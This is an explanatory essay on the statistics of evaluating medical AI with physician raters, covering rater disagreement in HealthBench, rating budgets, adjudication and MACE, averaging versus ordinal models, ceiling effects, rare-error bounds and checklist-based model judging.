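The number of raters each answer needs depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from the raters. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest analysis. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health conversations, with criteria written by physicians. The paper covers 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

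Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in the yes-or-no labels, because some physicians say yes more often than others. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The leftover variation includes differences between cases as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. They largely read all of it as disagreement. But if one answer about ear wax warns about the eardrum and another doesn't, every physician may correctly say yes to the first and no to the second, and the leftover will include that difference too.

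The rate at which two physicians disagree gives a rough way to separate the variance within cases from the variance between cases. If a share p of physicians would say yes to a case, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), and two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance within cases is therefore half the disagreement rate of 0.22, or about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18.

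| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Some physicians are more lenient | 0.004 | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are easier to meet | 0.029 | 15.8% |
| Answers differ on the same criterion | 0.042 | about 23% |
| Physicians disagree about the particular case | 0.106 | about 58% |

The leftover is the sum of the last two rows, so more than a quarter of it is the difference between good and bad answers, which is what an evaluation is supposed to measure.

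No physician judged the same case twice, so these data cannot show whether the 58% reflects settled opinions or inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the leftover. They base this on a study in which pathologists rereading biopsies with abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, but reading a biopsy is a very different task.

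The choice of physicians still matters, despite the 2.4% figure. A variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of 0.066, so the share of answers a physician says yes to is typically six or seven percentage points above or below the average. These differences average out over 186 physicians but not over two or three. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three raters with a respectable kappa of 0.64 judged 54%, 52% and 70% of the same responses appropriate, so the system would have looked much safer if only the third had rated it.

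### Dividing 300 judgments

Suppose an evaluator can pay for 300 yes-or-no judgments to estimate how often one system's answers are acceptable, and the answers vary as much as the HealthBench cases do. With n answers and r ratings of each, the standard error of the estimate is

standard error = √(0.07 / n + 0.11 / (n × r))

The 0.07 is the variance between cases, and the 0.11 is the variance within them. Rating 100 answers three times gives a standard error of √(0.0007 + 0.00037), or about 0.033, while rating 300 answers once gives √(0.00023 + 0.00037), or about 0.025. Both plans use 300 judgments, so the second term is the same, but rating more answers reduces the first. Matching the precision of 300 single ratings with three ratings per answer would take about 530 judgments.

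For machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also recommends using one rater per item and as many different items as the budget allows.

However, rating each answer only once can't show whether raters disagree. If the raters ignored the answers and tossed coins, about half the answers would pass and the standard error would be 0.029, which would look acceptable. Some answers therefore need a second rating, and spending some of the raters' time on this reduces precision very little.

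| How to use 300 judgments | Answers rated | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All answers once | 300 | 0.025 |
| 50 answers twice, 200 once | 250 | 0.026 |
| 100 answers twice, 100 once | 200 | 0.028 |
| All answers twice | 150 | 0.029 |
| All answers three times | 100 | 0.033 |

Fifty pairs are enough to catch a criterion that raters have badly misunderstood, but not to measure agreement closely. If the true disagreement rate is 22%, the estimate will usually fall between 11% and 33%. A hundred pairs narrow this to between 14% and 30%. The evaluator should choose the answers at random and vary which raters are paired, so that each rater overlaps with several others. Picking only contentious answers would exaggerate disagreement, and such answers are hard to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disputed cases from features such as answer length and the wording of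 the criterion, but did only slightly better than chance.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats each judgment as if it came from a different physician. If three physicians share the work equally, differences in their leniency add an error that rating more answers cannot remove. The standard errors become about 0.045 for 300 answers rated once and 0.050 for 100 answers rated three times, so most of the advantage of single ratings disappears. Hiring ten physicians to rate 30 answers each reduces the standard error to 0.032. Leniency matters less when comparing systems, provided each physician rates the same share of every system's answers.

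In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models using real ratings of social media comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. When they ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to show a significant difference in accuracy, but it took 2,500 when they accounted for them.

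The calculation applies to estimating an average, for which one rating per answer is best. Finding out how opinion divides takes more than one. Pandita and colleagues also cite earlier work in which extra ratings per item helped more than extra items, but in that research the models predict people's ratings, and some of the measures compare the whole spread of opinion about an item, which a single rating can't show. When Pandita and colleagues ran their own simulations, the best number of ratings per item ranged from one to 100, depending on the data and the measure.

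Extra answers can also cost more than extra ratings. Three hundred answers from one system require 300 questions, and each may need its own checklist. At the $29.50 per checklist in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, checklists for the 200 additional questions would cost $5,900, while 300 ratings would cost about $500 at the pace and pay of the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study. Rating fewer answers more often may then be better value.

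Finally, the calculation doesn't apply to judging single answers, each of which needs several ratings. With the HealthBench variances, the reliability of a single judgment is 0.07 / 0.18, or 0.39. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of r ratings:

reliability of r ratings = r × single reliability / (1 + (r − 1) × single reliability)

Averaging three ratings raises reliability to 0.66, and it takes seven to pass 0.8. The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the reliability of a single rater from a published figure for an average. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 and calls its expert scoring highly reliable, but these figures are for the average of five experts. They imply 0.37 to 0.76 for one expert.

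An evaluator comparing many systems can also give more ratings to the best ones as results come in. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) first rate every system on a few items, then choose which system to rate next with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With ten systems, the leader gets about 34% of further ratings and the last gets 3%. In simulations with translation data, this separated the top systems better than dividing ratings equally. The method would suit a hospital choosing one product, but not a regulator who needs to know how dangerous the worst one is.

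### Noise to average away, or information to report

Researchers dispute whether disagreement between raters needs resolving. Some treat it as noise, because they think an answer either meets a criterion or doesn't. Borgohain and Mariathas use three terms from a book by Daniel Kahneman and two coauthors: "level noise" is a rater's general leniency, "pattern noise" is a rater's particular reaction to certain cases, and "occasion noise" is variation in the same rater from one day to the next. Other researchers treat differences between raters as data. Pandita and colleagues argue that merging ratings into one label erases these differences, and *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) keeps every rating of every item in the analysis instead of averaging them.

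Disagreement among physicians hardly affects a system's average score, but it affects what the average means. Suppose physicians accept each of two systems' answers 80% of the time. With the first system, every physician accepts the same 80% of answers and rejects the rest. With the second, each answer is acceptable to four physicians in five. The first system's developers know which answers to fix, while the second system's developers have to find out what the objecting physicians want.

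One way to decide which view fits a given set of ratings is to check whether raters repeat their own choices. Kocaman's physicians mostly did, but they disagreed with each other, which suggests differences of opinion. Hwang and colleagues found similar differences when they compared experts' overall preferences with the scores they gave on separate criteria. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

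The other is whether more information would settle the matter. Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
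| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The second row doesn't show more disagreement than the first, as we would expect it to if physicians disagreed mainly because medicine itself is unsettled. This favours the view that better questions and instructions could prevent some disagreement. However, the labels account for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. They also describe the question and not the answer, and physicians may easily agree that an answer should admit the evidence is uncertain.

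Deleting every question with missing context would improve agreement between raters but make the test less realistic, because patients often leave out details. It is better to tell raters what to assume. For the ear-wax question, raters could be told that the state of the patient's eardrum is unknown, and that an acceptable answer must either ask about it or warn about it.

### Majority vote, adjudication and MACE

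An evaluator who needs one label per answer can take a majority vote, which is easy to compute and explain. But it needs at least three raters, and 94.1% of HealthBench cases had only two, so most of the disputes there were ties. Majority voting also discards minority judgments. If only one physician in three notices that an answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, the answer is still labelled safe. In the example above, majority voting would give the first system 80% and the second 100%.

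In adjudication, another expert or the original raters together settle each disagreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed 80% to 89% of the time on whether an answer was correct, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.66, and their disagreements were then resolved into final labels. If two physicians rate 300 answers and disagree on 22%, a third has to read only 66, which takes about four and a half hours and costs about 110 dollars at Bologna and colleagues' rates.

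Adjudication works best when somebody can look up the right answer, such as the maximum dose of a drug. When raters disagree about a matter of judgment, such as whether a patient needed to hear about a rare side effect, the more senior or more stubborn physician may simply prevail in the discussion. The raters should therefore score independently first, and an outside adjudicator shouldn't know who gave which score. If only disagreements are adjudicated, nobody reviews the answers on which both raters made the same mistake, so the adjudicator should also see a few answers on which they agreed.

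Models of rater competence estimate how reliable each rater is without consulting another expert. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that every answer has one true label, which the rater either recognises or guesses at. It also assumes that each rater has their own probability of recognising the label and their own guessing habits. The program starts with rough values for these, uses them to estimate the true labels, re-estimates the raters' values from those labels, and repeats until the values settle. Raters who often match the labels that others support gain influence over the estimated labels.

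Suppose three students judge whether an answer contradicts a patient's notes. The first recognises the truth 90% of the time and the other two 30%. Otherwise they guess, and all three guess "no contradiction" nine times in ten. If the first student reports a contradiction and the other two don't, MACE would label the answer a contradiction despite the majority vote. The probability of a contradiction is 98% if both labels are equally likely beforehand, which is MACE's usual assumption, and 82% if only one answer in ten contains a contradiction.

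This happened often in the hospital study. Soni and Demner-Fushman counted 101 of 2,800 answers (3.6%) as contradicting the notes by majority vote and 393 (14.0%) according to MACE. At least 292 of the answers MACE labeled as contradictory therefore lacked a majority for that label. These answers may contain real errors that only the most careful student noticed, or MACE may have given too much weight to a rare label. Nobody adjudicated the answers, so it's unclear which explanation is right. A physician could have read all 292 in about 19 hours, for less than 500 dollars.

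The choice of method mattered much less for ranking the 28 systems. Rankings from MACE and from adding up the students' scores had Kendall correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. For whether an answer addressed the question, the correlation was still 0.96 when MACE received only one rating per answer. This somewhat overstates how well single ratings work, because each was also one of the three ratings in the total, but it supports spreading ratings over many answers when the aim is a ranking.

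MACE estimates raters' competence from their agreement with each other, so it can't correct mistakes they share. If two of three raters don't know about a drug interaction and the third does, MACE may rate the third as unreliable. Mixing in a few answers with known errors would show whether the raters MACE rates as reliable actually are.

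## Turning ratings into a comparison of systems

Most evaluators average each system's scores and rank the systems by mean. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a survey of research on computer-written text in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps between ratings as equally large, and only one justified doing so. A mean is easy to calculate and usually separates a good system from a bad one, but it can put two similar systems in the wrong order and hides rare dangerous answers.

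### The argument against averaging

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat a system as a lottery, in the economist's sense. Each question draws one of many possible answers, and each answer has some value to the rater. The average rating is an estimate of the lottery's expected value. Comparing these averages shows which system the rater prefers only under certain conditions, which the two argue evaluators often violate.

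Comparing systems by their mean rating requires the steps on the scale to be equally large. A physician may think that the step from 1 (dangerous) to 2 (poor) matters far more than the step from 4 to 5. Both steps change the mean by the same amount, so one answer that improves from 4 to 5 cancels out one that drops from 2 to 1. Standardising each rater's scores doesn't help, because it multiplies all of that rater's steps by the same factor.

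Rounding must affect all systems alike. Suppose a rater has a precise sense of what each answer is worth but has to round up to a whole point:

| System | Real values | Real mean | Ratings | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.1 and 2.1 | 2.1 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 3.0 and 2.0 | 2.5 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 |

Y is better by 0.4, but X gets the higher mean because rounding up adds 0.9 to each of X's answers and nothing to Y's. Rounding to the nearest point can also reverse the ranking. If X's answers are both worth 2.6 and Y's are worth 3.4 and 2.4, Y is better by 0.3, but the rounded means are again 3.0 for X and 2.5 for Y.

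These examples work because all of X's answers have the same value. If X's values were spread evenly from 1.6 to 2.6 and Y's from 2.0 to 3.0, rounding up would add an average of 0.5 to both, and Y would score higher. The quality of a real system's answers varies, so rounding alone probably reverses few rankings unless the systems are very close.

Raters must also use the scale in the same way. Suppose two physicians each give X a 5 and Y a 4, and a third gives X a 1 and Y a 4. Y has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.7, although two of the three physicians preferred X. The third may have noticed a dangerous error, or may just give more extreme scores than the others.

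Building on a 2003 proof by Craig Boutilier, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that solving this problem requires raters to agree on the best and worst possible answers and give them the same values. Printing the same numbers on everyone's form isn't enough. In machine translation, an evaluator can show every rater a correct and an incorrect translation. An open-ended question has no single best answer. The Mayo Clinic and the NHS, for example, give different advice on ear wax. Medical evaluators can at least define the bottom of the scale, for instance as advice that could cause lasting injury.

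Finally, comparing systems by their mean rating assumes that no single type of answer can make a system unusable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of offensive text, which can rule out a chatbot however good its other replies are. A hospital might likewise reject a system that occasionally recommends a fatal dose, and the mean rating would not reflect that.

### Asking raters about whole systems

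Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose system-level probabilistic assessment as an alternative. Each rater reads several answers from both systems, then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system is better than the other. The evaluator averages these estimates and tests whether the average differs from 50%. The evaluator can also check the estimates by asking the question the other way round and excluding raters whose two estimates total more than 110%. Raters can decide for themselves how much a terrible answer should count against several good ones.

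Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this on stories by four sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that is now long out of date. Ninety crowdworkers each read five stories from every model and five by people, without knowing the source of each. They rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also compared the systems directly. The researchers expected the crowdworkers to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, and human stories to those of the smallest model, Ada. They expected no preference between human stories and those of the largest model, Davinci.

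| Comparison | Expected winner | Average estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| People and Ada | People | 58.0% | +0.82 |
| People and Davinci | Neither | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

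The new method gave all five expected results, and the ratings gave only two. But the ratings also put the four models in the expected order, and failed on two of those comparisons only because the differences weren't significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also used a lenient threshold, accepting results at the 10% level, and the new method's result favoring people over Ada was significant only at that level. They argue that the ratings didn't fail for lack of data, since their tests had almost 100% power to detect differences of the size observed. But tests with that much power would have found those differences significant, so the calculation can't be right for the two comparisons that weren't.

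The method has other weaknesses, some of which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. It estimates how likely one system is to be better, but not how much better it is, so a hospital can't tell whether switching is worth the cost. Some raters don't understand probabilities. Others may habitually say 95% where a colleague would say 60%, which brings back the problem of raters using different ranges. The method also can't combine separate verdicts on accuracy, clarity and safety, so raters have to give an overall verdict as well.

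It also suits medicine poorly. If 90 physicians each read five answers from each of two systems, they read 900 answers, no more than in the earlier cost example, but the evaluator has to recruit 90 physicians instead of three. And if 3% of a system's answers are dangerous, about 86% of the physicians will see no dangerous answer among the five they read, and will judge the system without knowing about its worst fault.

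### How often averages mislead

Norman's widely cited paper *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010) argues that critics have exaggerated the danger of averaging ratings. Standard tests for comparing means assume that the means, not the individual scores, follow a bell curve. This is roughly true with more than five or ten scores per group, even if the scores are heavily skewed. Norman cites simulations from 1960 in which tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate had rates between 4% and 7% in 17 of 20 cases. A medical-education guide, *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, agrees with Norman.

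These simulations show that an analyst can reliably test whether two systems' mean scores differ, but not that the system with the higher mean gives better answers. Norman recognises that the relationship between scores and underlying quality may not be linear, but thinks the studies of skewed data settle the matter. This step is weak because the distortion comes from the scale, so estimating the mean more precisely doesn't remove it.

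Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating ratings as ordinary numbers can produce false differences, miss real ones and reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several rating questions doesn't fix this. In the three psychology journals they searched, every article that mentioned Likert scales and analysed such ratings treated them as ordinary numbers.

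A reversal can happen when the quality of one system's answers varies much more than the other's. Suppose the underlying quality of each system's answers follows a bell curve. System A has an average of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while system B has an average of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2. Raters round to the nearest whole point but can't go above 5 or below 1.

| System | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean rating | Average quality |
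|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 1% | 41% | 58% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| B | 4% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 60% | 4.2 | 5.0 |

B has the higher average quality but the lower mean rating, because the scale captures how bad its worst answers are but understates how good its best ones are. A physician might still reasonably choose A, because 4% of B's answers got the lowest rating and excellent answers to other patients don't make up for that. Correcting the average for the scale's limits can therefore favour the more dangerous system.

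An evaluator can check whether unequal steps matter without fitting a model, by comparing the share of each system's answers at or above each point of the scale. If one system has the larger share at every point, it has the higher mean regardless of the size of the steps, as long as a higher score is always better. Here B leads on answers rated 5 (60% to 58%), but A leads on answers rated at least 4 (99% to 77%), so which system is better depends on the size of each step. B's lead of two percentage points could also be due to chance.

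### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression is a way to compare systems without assuming equal steps. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain the most common version in a tutorial for psychologists. The model assumes that each answer has an underlying quality on a continuous scale and that raters divide this scale with cut-offs. An answer between the first and second cut-offs gets a 2, for example. If q is a system's average quality, the probability of rating k is

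P(rating = k) = Φ(cut-off k − q) − Φ(cut-off k−1 − q)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The lowest rating has no cut-off below it, so its second term is 0, and the highest has none above it, so its first term is 1.

On a three-point scale with cut-offs at −1 and 1, a system with an average quality of 0 gets 16% bad, 68% acceptable and 16% good ratings. Raising its average quality by 0.5 changes these to 7%, 62% and 31%. The software starts with the observed ratings and searches for the cut-offs and average qualities that best explain them. The cut-offs can be any distance apart, but the standard version assumes that answer quality varies by the same amount in every system. The analyst has to relax that assumption for cases like A and B.

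The analyst can add a term for each rater and each question, so that a strict physician or a hard question doesn't count against a system. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated comparisons of two text-writing systems and analysed them with an ordinal model of this kind and with its numerical counterpart. The ordinal model needed about 50 texts to detect differences that the numerical model needed 100 to detect. Halving the number of answers would save a medical evaluator a lot of money, but the saving may be smaller in practice because the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which favoured the ordinal analysis.

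Numerical and ordinal analyses of real ratings often agree. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated how well short labels described concepts inside a language model. Model-written labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and human-written labels averaged 3.50. The numerical analysis estimated the difference at 0.47 points, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.65. In the ordinal analysis, the odds of reaching any given score were 2.38 times as high for the model's labels, with an interval of 1.23 to 4.01. Both analyses favoured the model's labels, though the ordinal interval came closer to no difference. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, ordinal models also supported the direction of the original findings.

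Subtracting one rating from another treats an improvement from 1 to 2 as equal to one from 4 to 5, and using ordinal regression afterwards doesn't remove that assumption. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) subtracted ratings of human answers from ratings of models' answers, then used an ordinal model on the differences.

Correcting for differences between raters matters most when they don't all rate the same mix of systems. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) propose a model that allows for unequal steps on the rating scale, strict raters and hard questions. They tried a version of it on a general chatbot test with GPT-4 as the judge. They also corrected for the order and length of answers and for GPT-4's preference for its own family of models. The corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected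 one, so about one pair of systems in ten changed order.

Suppose a lenient physician gives an average rating of 4.3 and a strict one 3.5 for answers of the same quality. If the lenient physician rates 80% of system A's answers and 20% of system B's, and the strict one rates the rest, A's mean will be 0.48 points higher even though its answers are no better. Giving each physician the same share of both systems' answers removes this difference without modelling. The evaluator can then report means and use ordinal regression as a check. If the two methods give conflicting results, the evaluator should be able to find the reason in the full distribution of ratings.

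### When every system scores near the top

Good systems can also be hard to tell apart because most of their answers score near the top of the scale. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave 100 textbook cases with open-ended questions to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two specialists scored each response from 1 to 6 on diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety, for a total of 4 to 24. They also flagged any response that gave clearly unsafe advice or clearly went against guidelines.

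| System | Mean total (standard deviation) | Mean for safety | Flagged responses in 100 | 95% interval for flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 22.5 (2.0) | 5.6 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.1 (2.5) | 5.4 | 4 | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.6 (2.6) | 5.2 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |

All three averages fall within a tenth of the scale. If ChatGPT's totals followed a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, about 23% would exceed the maximum of 24. Many of its responses must therefore be at or near the maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. A much better successor could average at most 1.5 points more, so an evaluator couldn't tell from these cases how much better it was.

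Ulutaş and Pekmezci could still distinguish ChatGPT from the other two because they compared scores case by case. The half-point difference between Gemini and DeepSeek was not significant. Those two may be equally good, or the cases may have been too easy to reveal a difference. All three answered at least 94% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, which suggests the cases were easy for them.

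If most answers in a pilot get the top score, the best remedy is to use harder questions. Adding points to the scale will help only if raters can describe what separates a very good answer from a perfect one. Raters could also choose between two answers, though this method has the limits described earlier.

### Rare harm

Adding up the four scores also hides dangerous responses. A response with full marks for diagnosis, interpretation and management but the lowest mark for safety would total 19. That is within one standard deviation of DeepSeek's average, so the total would not stand out.

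Averaging over many answers hides the worst ones. On a five-point scale, changing three answers in 100 from a 5 to a 1 lowers the mean by only 0.12, and improving 12 other answers from a 4 to a 5 cancels the drop. A developer who polished the wording of routine answers could therefore raise the mean while the system became more dangerous.

The remedy is still to count severe errors separately, but a count of zero doesn't prove that a system is safe. If a share p of its answers is dangerous, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

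p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 100 answers, p is 2.95%, so a system that gives dangerous advice to nearly three patients in 100 would still pass the test one time in 20. If it answered 10,000 patients a week, almost 300 of them would get dangerous advice.

| Answers with no severe error | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

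Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials that detected no side effects, but warns readers to also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Physicians reading answers can also miss problems. If they notice only 70% of dangerous answers, finding none in 100 is compatible with a rate of 4.2%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If 40 of the 100 questions are about children, the limit for those questions is about 7%.

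### Intervals and sample size

The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare errors. With no severe errors in 100 answers, it runs from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the system is safe. With ChatGPT's two flagged responses, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, while the exact interval that Ulutaş and Pekmezci report goes up to 7.0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several methods on simulated data and found that with 100 questions the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for no errors in 100 answers runs from 0% to 3.7%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the 3% given by the rule of three because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above that limit.

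Intervals must also account for repeated ratings of the same question. In the previous section's example of 100 answers rated three times, treating the 300 ratings as independent would give a standard error of 0.024 instead of 0.033. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated scores on related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the unclustered one.

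For average ratings, the analyst can cluster by question. For severe errors, settling on one verdict per answer before calculating the interval is simpler. If each system gave several answers to every question and none contained a severe error, a cautious analyst would apply the rule of three to the number of questions rather than the number of answers. Resampling the questions would not give a useful interval in that case, because every new sample would also contain no severe errors.

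When two systems answer the same questions, the analyst should subtract one system's score from the other's on each question and calculate the interval from these differences. This removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. If the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores this way halves the variance of the comparison. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates paired and clustered intervals.

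The evaluator can use the same differences to decide how many questions to buy. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula, with one answer per system, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / (difference to detect)²

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions, but the variance contains an arithmetic error, and the correct number is 727.

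Suppose 2% of one system's answers and 5% of another's contain severe errors, as with the flagged responses from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the differences is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.067, and n is about 585 questions. Rating each answer once would require 1,170 ratings, which would take about 78 hours and cost about $1,940 at the pace and pay of Bologna and colleagues' physicians. With 100 questions, the chance of detecting the difference would be about one in five.

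An evaluator who can't get answers to 585 questions rated can choose riskier questions, such as those about drug doses or symptoms that need emergency care. If the two systems' error rates on those questions were 10% and 25%, 97 questions would be enough. The results would show which system is safer on risky questions, but not how often either one endangers patients in ordinary use.

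## Cutting expert time with checklists and model judges

In the last example, comparing two systems' severe-error rates took 1,170 physician ratings, and adding a third system would take another 585. An evaluator who can't collect that many ratings can have physicians write a checklist for each question, then use a language model to check each answer against it.

A checklist falls between a reference answer and a rating. The evaluator pays for it once per question, as for a reference, but it can accept good answers that are worded differently. For example, "Don't do this if you have a hole in your eardrum" and "safe only when the drum is intact" have no words in common, but both satisfy a checklist item that requires a warning about perforated eardrums.

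Clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* spent 17.7 minutes on each accepted checklist, which can be used to check every system's answer to the same case. Three raters who need 239 seconds each together spend about 12 minutes on a single answer. If clinicians and raters earn the same and the model's checking costs almost nothing, checklists are cheaper than ratings when two or more systems are evaluated.

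Narrow criteria may also give more repeatable results. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors each went through the same ten scenarios with primary care physicians and two AI systems. On criteria written for each scenario, the rankings from the two actors' consultations had Kendall correlations of 0.55 to 0.92. Several of the broader ratings, which used the same wording for every scenario, were less reproducible. These correlations are rough because the study compared only the physicians and two AI systems, on only ten scenarios.

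### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known test of this type, in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model must answer. TechRound reports that 262 doctors helped build it, that the conversations are in 49 languages, and that the checklists contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. An answer earns up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, or loses points if the criterion describes a fault. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail.

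GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score for one conversation is then

score = points for all criteria met, minus penalties / total positive points available

The overall score is the average over all conversations. A single conversation can score below zero, but a negative average counts as zero. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical fine-tuning, reports a score of 0.0 for the small model Apertus-8B on the hardest conversations because the model's average was negative.

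The table applies the formula to the question about peroxide and ear wax. The criteria, points and answers are invented. Answer A is brief and covers only peroxide and the eardrum. Answer B is fuller, but ends by recommending a cotton bud for any remaining wax.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against flushing if the eardrum has a hole or a tube | +8 | Yes | Yes |
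| Says peroxide is usually harmless in a healthy ear | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises water at body temperature | +4 | No | Yes |
| Says to see a doctor about pain, discharge or hearing loss | +3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends putting a cotton bud in the ear canal | −6 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 13 | 14 |
| Score (out of 20 positive points) | | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Answer B scores higher despite the bad advice, because its two minor merits earn seven points and the cotton bud advice loses six. A penalty of 10 would reverse the order. But if a checklist offers 40 positive points, even a penalty of 10 removes only a quarter of the maximum score. Weighted points can therefore hide a dangerous sentence much as an average rating does, so the evaluator should separately list the answers that incurred severe penalties.

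The score also depends on whether GPT-4.1 applies the criteria correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This standard is reasonable but not very high, since physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed.

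### HealthBench Professional and its physician-written answers

HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical tests, reran it on eight current models and found that it distinguished between them only to a limited extent. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test that OpenAI had released by then. The test's 525 tasks come from physicians' conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. They concern patient care, writing and documentation, or medical research. For each task, at least three physicians wrote and revised the checklist in three phases.

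Hicks and colleagues selected the tasks from 15,079 candidates so that those difficult for recent OpenAI models were about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool. In about a third of the tasks, physicians deliberately tested the model's weaknesses. The results therefore don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

Physicians in the relevant specialty also answered every task themselves, with web access and no time limit. Their answers scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.

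Physicians wrote both the checklists and the answers, so a score below 50 means that one group of specialists often omitted what another group thought worth points. The omissions may have been serious, or the checklists may reward details that a good clinician would leave out when replying to a colleague. An evaluator could find out by showing a third group of physicians the human and model answers, with the sources hidden, and asking which omissions would affect the patient. Until then, the 43.7 shows how much of the checklist physicians cover unprompted, but it isn't a measure of how well they treat patients.

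The tasks were selected for being hard for OpenAI's models, which should, if anything, have favoured the physicians. But OpenAI designed the test, ran the process that produced the checklists and makes the winning product.

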